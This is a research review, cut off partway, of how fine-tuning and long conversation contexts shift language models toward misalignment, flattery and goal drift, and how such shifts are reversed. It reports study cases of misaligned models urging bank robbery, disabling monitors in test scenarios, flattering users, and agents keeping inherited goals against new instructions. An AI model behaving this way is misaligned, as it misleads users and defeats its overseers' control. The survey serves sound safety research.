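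Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that had become stronger during training. The most influential one was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona". Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from ordinary text, and strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to make bad advice more probable, but it also brings out that character's other traits.

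The same direction is strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a character, so text alone can activate it.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn a narrow bad behaviour by itself, but that the general version is more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed in advance did not predict emergent misalignment.

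The effects of training do not always spread this far. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on advice that was correct in its context, such as telling researchers to keep their data so that others can check the results. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. The share of misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, while results on most unrelated tests hardly changed. The activation directions associated with each type of misalignment were nearly unrelated to one another, so these models had not acquired a single general tendency toward misalignment.

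The second premise is therefore true as a claim about what training can do. Training an assistant on flattery might make it dishonest in general, or it might only make it overpraise books.

### The same spread from examples in the context

Bad examples from a narrow domain can also cause emergent misalignment when they appear in the context. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits this finding to Afonin and colleagues, who explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context. Instructions to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

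The closest comparison of context and fine-tuning is *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues. They used harmless biographical facts that together pointed to a notorious historical figure. Earlier research had shown that a model fine-tuned on such facts takes on the figure's identity and some of his attitudes. With the facts only in its context, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the identity after about ten of them. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and from about 91 to 74 on a wider set of 38 questions. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity almost as readily, but its score stayed between 70 and 80.

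Context did not reproduce every effect of fine-tuning, however. Three other sets of facts, about cities, dishes and birds, had shifted models when used for fine-tuning but had essentially no effect when placed in the context, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suspect that context can only bring out a character the model already knows well from its training text. An ingratiating assistant is surely such a character, so this limit does little to protect the novelist.

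In a more controlled comparison that did not involve values, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages, which are sets of symbol strings that follow a made-up grammar. They gave each model the same strings either as training data or as context and compared the probabilities it then assigned to new strings. The two methods produced similar probabilities while the model had only partly learned the language, but the results diverged as it became more proficient. If values behave like grammars, which is a large assumption, context would resemble fine-tuning less as drift became more severe, and severe drift is what people most want to reverse.

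### Behaviour to continue and documents to consult

Fine-tuning on bad answers trains the model to produce them. A context can contain the same answers for other reasons, such as when a search returns a document that quotes them. Liu and colleagues tested whether it matters how the answers are presented. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers on one subject, either risky finance or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions. One version presented the answers as behaviour to continue, and the other presented the same answers, word for word, as documents to consult.

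| Share of misaligned replies | As behaviour to continue | As documents |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |

The gap was almost as large on the 35 of these questions that were unconnected with money, danger, health or crime. It was larger, at 51 to 68 percentage points, on a separate set of 35 questions chosen to bring out bad traits. One of those was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. The model that had read the answers as behaviour to continue recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, while the model that had read them as documents suggested learning a few basic phrases. Human raters judged a sample of replies to the original 64 questions without knowing which version they came from, and found a gap similar to the one in the table.

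Misaligned replies required both harmful content and an invitation to continue it. When explicitly asked to carry on in the manner of the documents, Gemini gave misaligned replies 54.3% of the time after harmful documents and never after safe documents of the same length.

The effects of context and fine-tuning on a model's values both seem to depend on whether the bad answers count as evidence of how this assistant behaves. Text that the model merely read had almost no effect on its values. Similarly, when Betley and colleagues trained a copy of a model on insecure code that the user had requested, it stayed aligned on the standard questions.

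The novelist's conversation falls between Liu and colleagues' two versions, because the assistant's own earlier turns contain the flattery but nobody has told it to continue. The researchers tested something similar by putting the harmful answers into genuine earlier turns. When a neutral message followed, at most 4.8% of replies were misaligned. When the message asked the model to continue in the same way, the rate was 45.7% to 52.4% for Gemini and 19.0% to 35.2% for Grok 4.1. The novelist's thanks for each compliment might work as a weak request to continue. If they don't, the assistant may keep flattering her about the book without its other priorities changing much.

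Models also differ widely. When the harmful answers were presented as behaviour to continue, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies about 11% of the time in finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none in either version, but the test had only 32 replies per version. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of several percent, but not with Gemini's 30%. Those three models may still drift in other ways, as Geng and colleagues found earlier GPT and Claude models did in debates.

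With one set of finance examples, Gemini's misalignment rate fell from 40.6% after two examples to 7.8% after 64, and the model refused more often in the longer contexts. This pattern matches neither a training run nor the S-shaped curve from the questionnaire experiments. With only one set of examples, it is unclear whether their number, content or length caused the drop.

It is also unclear whether context and training work through the same internal mechanism. In the open model gpt-oss-20B, Liu and colleagues found a direction in the activations associated with the combination of harmful content and a request to continue. Subtracting it reduced misalignment no more clearly than subtracting control directions, whereas subtracting Wang and colleagues' toxic persona direction had reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models. The two groups used different models and different ways of finding a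 direction, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### How easily further training undoes the shift

Most experiments count against the third premise. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 answers containing insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

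In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on unpopular tastes in art, then trained it on 2,000 harmless examples. Its average misalignment on four tests fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. Correct financial or medical advice, general-knowledge questions and practice at recognising the model's own summaries all worked about equally well. Two of the tests were scenarios where the model could disable a monitoring system or frame a colleague, so the recovery extended beyond opinions. One of the two open models in the study recovered less completely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found low misalignment after retraining in three open models, mostly regardless of how the new data related to the old.

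Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Forty good examples seemed to restore the model and protect it from the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round misaligned the model again.

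In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat, after which 28.5% of its answers were misaligned. A rewriting model then corrected a quarter of the bad answers, with instructions to stay within 25% of their original length. A short round of further training on the corrections reduced the rate to 2.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary chat answers, matched in length, reduced it only to 14.9%, so length is unlikely to explain the recovery, and the correct content explains part of it. Correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well as the corrections, reducing the rate to 2.5%. If conversations worked the same way, the novelist would not need to retract each compliment separately, because honest feedback on other chapters could work as well.

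Epifano also tried to prevent misalignment, rather than repair it, by correcting the bad data before training. Correcting half of the bad answers lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 14.1%, while deleting the same half lowered it only to 26.3%. Both methods left the other half of the bad answers in the training data, and neither produced a model as aligned as the original. Similarly, removing only some of the flattery from a conversation could achieve much less than removing all of it.

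The similarity between the 28.5% after training and Gemini's 30.6% with bad examples in its context is weak evidence that the two shifts are alike. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed. The rate also depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions.

### What retraining leaves behind

A low rate of misaligned answers does not show that retraining has erased the shift. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, some misaligned behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suspect that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment and leaves the originally trained behaviour in place. Epifano's repaired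 models scored more than 10 points lower (out of 100) on medical questions than the model had before any of this training.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training that caused it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest chat. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. In another test, a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python text, a format that resembles the coding tasks. There, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o, so the retraining had worked well but not perfectly.

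Much more misalignment remained when the bad and good examples were mixed in one training set. When one-fifth of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the figure was 22.3% when the questions included the coding cue. The model had apparently learned to give misaligned answers mainly when the cue was present.

A model can learn the same kind of conditional behaviour from context. Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about their historical figure with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers and put a formatting tag around only the facts. The model then adopted the figure's identity when a question had the tag and stayed closer to the normal assistant when it didn't. After a correction, the novelist's conversation also contains a mix of examples, with flattery after warm messages and bluntness after an irritated one.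 The assistant might learn to be honest only when she sounds annoyed, and a test using only annoyed questions wouldn't detect this.

### Undoing a trained shift with text

Bakman and colleagues tried to correct their faulty fine-tuned models through context alone, without retraining them. Giving the models between 2 and 32 examples of appropriate answers from the affected area nearly removed the faults, except in Llama-3-8B on gender equality. Training on animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal, had led that model to give misaligned answers to 51.1% of gender equality questions. A general instruction to consider the context reduced privacy failures by up to 6 percentage points but sometimes increased failures in the other areas.

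Text in the context can thus override a change in the weights, at least in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Berczi and colleagues found that it is less effective after more training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then filled its context with ordinary assistant answers that contradicted the persona. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data and 14% after five.

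The researchers say that the persona "crystallises" with more training. Their own formula allows a simpler reading. It puts training and context on the same log-odds scale:

$$\log O(\text{persona})=\text{prior}+\Delta_{\text{training}}+\Delta_{\text{context}}$$

Before the contrary answers, the model claimed the figure's identity 71% of the time after two passes (log-odds of about 0.9) and 99% after five (about 4.6). If the contrary answers subtracted 3 from the log-odds in both cases, a number invented for illustration, the model would claim the identity 11% of the time after two passes and 83% after five. The rate would fall by 60 points in the first case and only 16 in the second, even though the persona had not become more resistant to contrary text. On this reading, more contrary text might still work, provided that its effect keeps adding up.

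The formula supports the analogy about as strongly as a theory could, because it treats training and context as interchangeable. But it also implies that how hard a shift is to correct depends on its size, whether training or context caused it. Knowing that thirty turns of flattery resemble some amount of training would not help the novelist unless she also knew how much training.

In the lightly trained models, the first four to eight contrary answers made the persona more likely. Berczi and colleagues think that the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and so triggered the persona before the content of the answers took effect. In another version of the experiment, they trained the model to show the persona only in response to tagged questions. Contrary answers with the tag then reduced the persona's frequency from 60% to 0%, but contrary answers without the tag raised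 it to 72%. A correction may therefore have to resemble the situations in which the drift appears, and a general complaint about flattery does not.

### Where the argument breaks

In the argument's first premise, "change to the weights" means the temporary update that matches a context for one token, but in the second and third premises it means a lasting change that applies to every token of every conversation. Experiments on how hard a lasting change is to remove therefore provide little evidence about a temporary one.

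The third premise is also mostly false for the light fine-tuning in these experiments, apart from the residue that appears with cues, but this does not make the opposite conclusion true. Training repairs a model by repeatedly measuring its errors and adjusting its weights to reduce them, and a chat message can do neither. A shift that 120 training examples remove might therefore persist after 120 requests in a chat. Berczi and colleagues' heavily trained model is an example of text failing where further training might succeed.

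Liu and colleagues tested the effect of context directly. They placed harmful answers in a user message with an instruction to continue them, which made 40.0% to 56.2% of Gemini's replies misaligned. When they added a system message that described this material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 replies in any of the four conditions was misaligned. Harmful text can therefore be neutralised without being deleted. However, the system message carried a developer's authority and was in place before the model first replied. The novelist has only a user's authority, and by turn 31 the assistant has already written pages of praise.

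The two kinds of change compare as follows:

| | Change made by fine-tuning | Change made by context |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Sometimes broad, as with insecure code, and sometimes confined to one area, as with privacy | Broad in some models when the text appears as behaviour to continue; small tests found no such spread in several others |
| Duration | Affects every later conversation until someone retrains the model or restores the old weights | Lasts while the text, or notes made from it, stays in the context |
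| Dependence on the query | The new weights are the same for every question, but cues from training can bring out hidden misbehaviour | The equivalent update differs for every token, and cues in the question can also switch the behaviour on |
| Means of reversal | Restoring the old weights is exact; retraining removes most of the shift on standard tests; examples in the context can mask it | Deleting the text is exact if no notes remain; added text can work, but its success depends on the model, the wording and the size of the shift |

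## What happens to drift when nobody corrects it

Suppose the novelist never asks for bluntness at turn 31 and carries on with chapter four. By turn 60, the assistant might flatter her more, flatter her just as much, or have gone back to being frank. She only has to wait if drift fades on its own, but if it grows, each turn of delay makes it harder to repair. Experiments on corrections also need a matching conversation that continues uncorrected, because the assistant might have recovered without the correction.

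### How much a longer history adds

Fifty turns of history can shift a model's answers no more than five do. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each question came either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier ones, most of which had the same answer. The history moved the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average, and 5 earlier turns moved it as much as 50 did. Five one-sided turns also had the same effect at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or scattered through it, so their influence had not faded 45 turns later.

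The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit describes it as movement towards the earlier answers, but under the paper's formula the negative average would mean movement away from them. Only the forum comments came close to a question of values, and their effect was the least certain of the three. The flat result also fits poorly with the idea that models weigh their context as evidence, since fifty examples should then have more effect than five unless the later ones are almost entirely redundant.

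In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real work. They collected 57 long sessions with coding agents, copied the context at various points and asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model typically replies that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it may name Python. A judge scored the replies from 0 (drifted) to 3 (the usual assistant manner). In a session of 1,242 user turns, the model scored lower at all 12 points than it did after meaningless filler of the same length. The gap averaged 0.72 and was already present at the first point.

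Liking Python is a persona trait rather than a value. The contexts were also only about 30,000 characters long, far too short to hold thousands of agent steps, so a late snapshot didn't necessarily contain more text than an early one. That alone could explain why the gap didn't grow.

Some drift keeps growing. In the debates that Geng and colleagues staged, stated beliefs shifted early, but behaviour was still shifting after ten rounds. Trading agents, discussed below, also drifted further the longer they had pursued a temporary goal.

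### The pull of the latest message

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a model reacts afresh to every message, and only seems to drift because the messages change. The alternative is that a model might drift because each turn pushes it a little further from where the last one left it.

Researchers recorded the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) while the models played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and while they answered as the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the characters' average activations to the default assistant's. A reply's position on this axis shows how closely the model's activations resemble those of the default assistant.

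Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one philosophical conversation, Qwen at first hedged about whether it was conscious. Later, after the user had mentioned that relatives were worried, it said, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

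The novelist wants help with editing, which is a safe kind of conversation, but she also makes emotional disclosures, which are risky. Disclosures like hers were among the messages that preceded the replies furthest from the assistant end.

To find out what determined the position, Lu and colleagues turned each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

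This is roughly what a model without memory would produce. Let the position $P_t$ depend only on the latest message $u_t$ and on random variation $\varepsilon_t$:

$$P_t=f(u_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

$$P_t-P_{t-1}=f(u_t)-f(u_{t-1})+\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

The change in position also depends on the previous message, which the prediction leaves out, and it includes random variation from both turns. If the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position and the effects of neighbouring messages have a correlation of 0.56, the latest message explains about 10% of the variation in the change. If a model instead kept its position from turn to turn and each message only shifted it slightly, the latest message would tend to explain the change better than the position.

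However, the users' messages also depended on the history. A simulated user who receives warm, validating replies may write something more desperate next, so that message carries information about everything before it. The analysis also pooled all four kinds of conversation, so a message about panic attacks indicates that the whole conversation resembles therapy. The prediction could therefore succeed even if the model were responding to all the earlier turns.

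A cleaner test is to give a model the same message after different conversation histories. When Simhi and colleagues did this, the previous reply alone affected refusals and sycophancy. The history therefore has some effect on how models respond, even if the latest message matters more.

One of Lu and colleagues' own conversations also supports this. Qwen had taken on an unscrupulous character at the user's request and complied with every unethical request. The user then asked for a series of ordinary explanations, which gradually brought Qwen's activations back into the assistant's normal range, although nobody had told it to drop the character. When the next unethical request came, Qwen refused in half of the samples, so its behaviour had only partly recovered even though its activations looked normal.

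So the novelist might get a plain answer if she asked about paper sizes, but a flattering one as soon as she mentioned her hopes again. If she saw only the first answer, she would think the drift had faded.

### Forcing the model back

A developer who controls the model's internals need not wait for a suitable message. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which sets a minimum for a model's position on the axis. For each token, it replaces the activations $h$ at a given layer by

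$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the current position on it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum function gives −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and the position becomes 5. If the position is 7, the function gives 0 and nothing changes. The formula changes $h$ only along $v$.

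The researchers set $\tau$ at roughly the default assistant's average position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. When prompts assigned the models harmful characters, the cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Other settings somewhat reduced the models' abilities. The researchers chose the best settings partly on these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the cap works.

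They also replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with the cap switched on. Qwen now answered with suitable caution and no longer encouraged the user's delusions, which shows that capping can prevent drift. But the cap was active from the first turn, so the drifted replies never entered the context. The replay therefore did not test whether capping would restore a model that has already written thirty turns of praise.

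Someone who can only type into a chat window also can't use capping. It may be the wrong tool for reducing flattery anyway, because it controls how assistant-like the model is, not how honest. When Lu and colleagues pushed a raw text predictor towards the assistant end, it increasingly described itself as friendly, kind and helpful. A model with all of these traits can still flatter a user by calling a $20,000 print run a brave investment.

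Position on the axis only moderately predicts a model's behavior. The further a model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more often its next answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Directions that change their meaning

Measuring drift from a model's activations assumes that a direction in them means the same thing at turn 30 as at turn 1. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that its meaning may change. They looked in Gemma 3 27B for a direction that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then replayed a conversation in which the assistant makes increasingly mystical claims about chakras.

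Afterwards, the direction still separated true answers from false ones on general science questions, but it had flipped on questions about chakras, so that false answers now looked true. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions only fell from 99% to 95%. In a simpler test, a direction separating ethical from unethical answers also flipped after a user announced that it was "opposite day".

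The flips happened quickly and could reverse just as quickly. In a text where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakra conversation, adding one exchange where the assistant criticised its earlier replies reversed much of the change in the representations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model adapts to the role it is playing rather than acquiring new beliefs. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

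They also tried steering the model with a fixed vector. The vector made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. Steering worked as expected after the conversation about consciousness, so the reversal doesn't always happen.

None of this shows that the Assistant Axis flips. But Lu and colleagues derived the axis from replies to single questions, so a low position on it late in a long conversation may mean something slightly different than it does in those replies. Judging drift by the model's answers avoids this problem.

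### An equilibrium, or only noise

*Drift No More?* proposes that drift neither grows without limit nor disappears, but settles at an equilibrium. The proposed equation describes $D_t$, a model's divergence from GPT-4.1 at turn $t$:

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t$$

where $g_t$ is the systematic change, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder. If $g_t$ is negative when divergence is high and positive when it is low, it acts like a spring that pulls the model towards a fixed level.

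To look for such a spring, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change at each turn:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t$$

The researchers estimated the equilibrium as the point where the average change is zero, $D=-a/b$. In the eight-turn task with conflicting style requests, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. The slope $b$ was negative for every model, which they took as evidence of a restoring force.

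A negative slope also appears when there is no such force. Suppose the divergence at each turn is a constant $\mu$ plus fresh random noise $e_t$ that is independent of the noise before it. Then

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=\mu-D_t+e_{t+1}$$

This is a line with slope −1 whose estimated equilibrium is the average $\mu$, and it explains half the variation in the changes. A very high value tends to be followed by a lower one because most values are lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) describes how, in biological data, measurement noise alone can make a change seem to depend on the starting value.

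The published fits look much like this:

| | Slope $b$ | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise (theory) | −1 | 0.50 | the average |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with reminders | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with reminders | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reminders | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

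The first GPT-4.1 row compares GPT-4.1 with itself, so there should be almost no drift for a force to correct, yet the line has the slope and fit that pure noise would give.

The slope of −2.44 also means that 17.6 is not a stable equilibrium. The fitted equation multiplies any deviation from equilibrium by $1+b$ at each turn, here −1.44. The divergence would therefore swing from one side of 17.6 to the other, ending up 44% further away each turn, so the fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is not a shift from one stable level to another. For the larger Llama model, the estimated equilibrium even rose slightly with reminders.

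These estimates are probably very uncertain too, because each line seems to rest on only seven points. Eight turns give seven changes, and the reported rank correlations are all values that seven points can produce. With seven points, the slopes for the 8B model would have standard errors of about 0.4 and 1.0, and neither would be clearly different from −1.

Divergence had no steady upward trend over the few turns measured, but that doesn't show that anything pulls a drifted model back. A model can also stabilize without recovering, as would an assistant that approved 80% of reckless plans at every turn from 12 to 60.

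A better experiment would first measure how much a model's answers vary by chance. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models' confidence rather than their values, does this by asking the same question five times in fresh contexts. Only variation beyond that counts as an effect of the conversation. The multi-turn part covered only 15 questions per model, but the design would suit larger studies of drift. To test whether a model recovers without correction, an experimenter could push it away from its usual behaviour and then continue with neutral turns.

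### Steered values that fade

Experiments on values provide better evidence for a return to the default. *Model vs. User* tested three models with a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the activations how strongly a reply expresses each of ten values. Each of the ten scenarios set either self-direction against security or universalism against power. Sometimes a system prompt or a steering vector pushed the assistant towards one of the two values, and sometimes a simulated user also pushed, in the same direction or the opposite one. The researchers ran each of the 570 resulting configurations five times for ten turns.

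All three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism by default. When the assistant and user pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched this leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, averaged over the conversation. It made little difference whether that side was the assistant or the user.

Some effects disappeared faster than the averages suggest. In one condition, Qwen3-14B had a system prompt to favour self-direction, while the user favoured security. Its score, the difference between the two values on the probe's scale, was 2.10 at turn 1 and between 0.1 and 0.4 from turn 2 onwards. The opening user message was the same in every condition, so the user's push began only at turn 2. The drop looks like a reaction to that first opposing message, much as the Assistant Axis results would suggest, rather than slow forgetting. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell more gently, from 1.13 to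 0.40, and the 8B version's score held steady.

A return to the default is easier to recognise when nobody argues for it. In another condition, both the system prompt and the user pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards power. Its replies moved towards power for three or four turns, then reversed, and favoured universalism again by turn 7. The system prompt's effect moved back towards the default in five of the six combinations of the three models and two pairs of values. The hundred-question test by Kim and colleagues, in which the effect of an initial instruction about benevolence faded, fits this pattern. They ran the questions 50 times in shuffled order, so the fading did not depend on which ones came last.

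Steering vectors wore off less than system prompts did, but they sometimes made replies much worse. One vector made Llama 3.1 8B's replies so repetitive that their coherence fell from 93 to about 24 out of 100.

A model's default can move during a conversation. With no push from either side, Qwen's score moved by 0.97 towards universalism and by 0.87 away from self-direction between the first turn and the last. A model that returns to its default at turn 10 may therefore still differ from its clean-context baseline.

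These results also depend on a moderately accurate probe. The researchers trained it on separate pieces of text and did not check its readings of conversations against human judgement. Since what a direction represents can change during a conversation, some of the apparent fading might be a change in what the probe measures.

The fading, if real, would help the novelist only if her assistant is frank by default. In tests by Yao and colleagues, fine-tuned models gave up correct answers as soon as a user disagreed, which suggests that some assistants lean towards pleasing people. If hers does, its default would strengthen the flattery.

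### Agents that carry on drifting

Drift is more persistent in agents with a long record of acting on a different goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt gave the agent the goal of reducing carbon emissions, but told it to maximise profit first, as a means to that goal, and then switch back. The agent had to notice by itself when the profit phase was over. These are assigned goals, not the model's own values, though choosing between them resembles choosing between values.

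The longer the profit phase lasted, the less reliably the agents returned to their original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always resumed buying low-emission shares, even after 64 steps, but in the hardest version it largely failed to sell the polluting shares it already held. Most agents similarly made the right new decisions but left the results of the old ones in place. The novelist's assistant might likewise start giving frank advice about marketing but never withdraw its approval of the print run.

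The experimenters then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the whole profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own actions with random text, drift increased with the number of such turns. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the correlations behind this finding were not statistically significant. When they emptied the context but kept the portfolio, drift no longer tended to increase after longer phases.

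Newer models resist pressure better, but many still continue a drift that is already in their context. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit and sent them messages urging them to care about emissions instead. Every model tested except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had the other models take over at step 31 of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted.

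Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had not drifted on their own, but they now adopted the inherited drift and usually drifted further. With reasoning switched on, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, where the inherited history included 32 steps of pursuing a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the right goal within ten steps.

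Even a new system prompt did not always change the models' behaviour. After they had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the experimenters rewrote the prompt to demand lower emissions and left the conversation history unchanged. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently continued to pursue profit, while Claude with reasoning mostly switched.

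How much drift persists also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of the inherited drift in this setting. Sorting a queue is simpler than rebuilding a portfolio, and each new ordering replaces the last, so the agent has no old holdings to sell.

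The experiments don't establish that drift fades when it comes from an instruction and persists when it comes from the model's own record. In the experiments with steered values, the early steered replies stayed in the context, yet the values faded. The drift of the trading agents persisted, but they had longer records and perhaps no strong default between profit and emissions to return to. No experiment has yet varied the length of the record and the strength of the default separately. We therefore can't conclude that the drift in the novelist's case would persist just because her context contains pages of the assistant's praise.

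### Where long conversations settle

In the trading experiments, someone had chosen the goal. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) instead examined where models end up when they talk mostly to each other. Pairs of models, sometimes two copies of the same one, debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a statement and the other opposing it.

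Conversations between copies of the same model began in similar ways but moved apart, and each model tended towards its own region, which the researchers call an attractor. They located these regions by turning every reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The regions were not sharply separate. By the researchers' measure of distance, at least half of the models had endpoints that were on average closer to another model's endpoints than to each other. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and so did discussions in which neither side had an assigned position. The researchers also mention Anthropic's 2025 report that in about 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with hardly any words.

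The regions mostly reflect style. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, commented on the conversation itself far more than other models. Ko and Geiping also had the models rate their agreement with the topic after each turn, which comes closer to measuring values. Without assigned positions, these ratings levelled off at different points for different models instead of becoming ever more extreme. With assigned positions, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutrality, while Grok 4.1 kept an extreme position throughout.

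When two different models talked, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself. One model often moved further than the other. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku only about a quarter. How far an uncorrected assistant drifts therefore depends on its partner as well as on the assistant, and a novelist who rewards every compliment keeps encouraging it to drift.

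These debates don't show what happens after one model stops influencing the other. An experimenter could let Claude Haiku shift GPT-4.1 nano toward Haiku's manner for ten turns, then replace Haiku with a neutral partner and see whether GPT-4.1 nano returns to its own manner. If it did, that manner would be an "attractor" in the strict sense, a state that a system returns to after a disturbance, and waiting might be a reasonable strategy for some kinds of drift.

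## Retraction and reset compared with deleting the history

Drift may not fade by itself, so the novelist will probably have to intervene. She could take back her remark about being hurt, ask the assistant to ignore the last thirty turns, or delete them. Shnaidman compared repairs like these in September 2026, in the most direct test of recovery so far, although the test used factual questions rather than values.

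### The experiment

Shnaidman tested seven open models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. There were therefore fourteen pairs of model and question set.

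For every question, a program picked one of the wrong answers at random, and a simulated user endorsed that answer in three messages, saying first that it "might be" correct, then that they were "pretty sure", and finally that it was "definitely" correct. The model replied to each message, so its own replies also became part of the history. The user then wrote "Maybe ignore my earlier preference". The actual repair came after that, together with the question.

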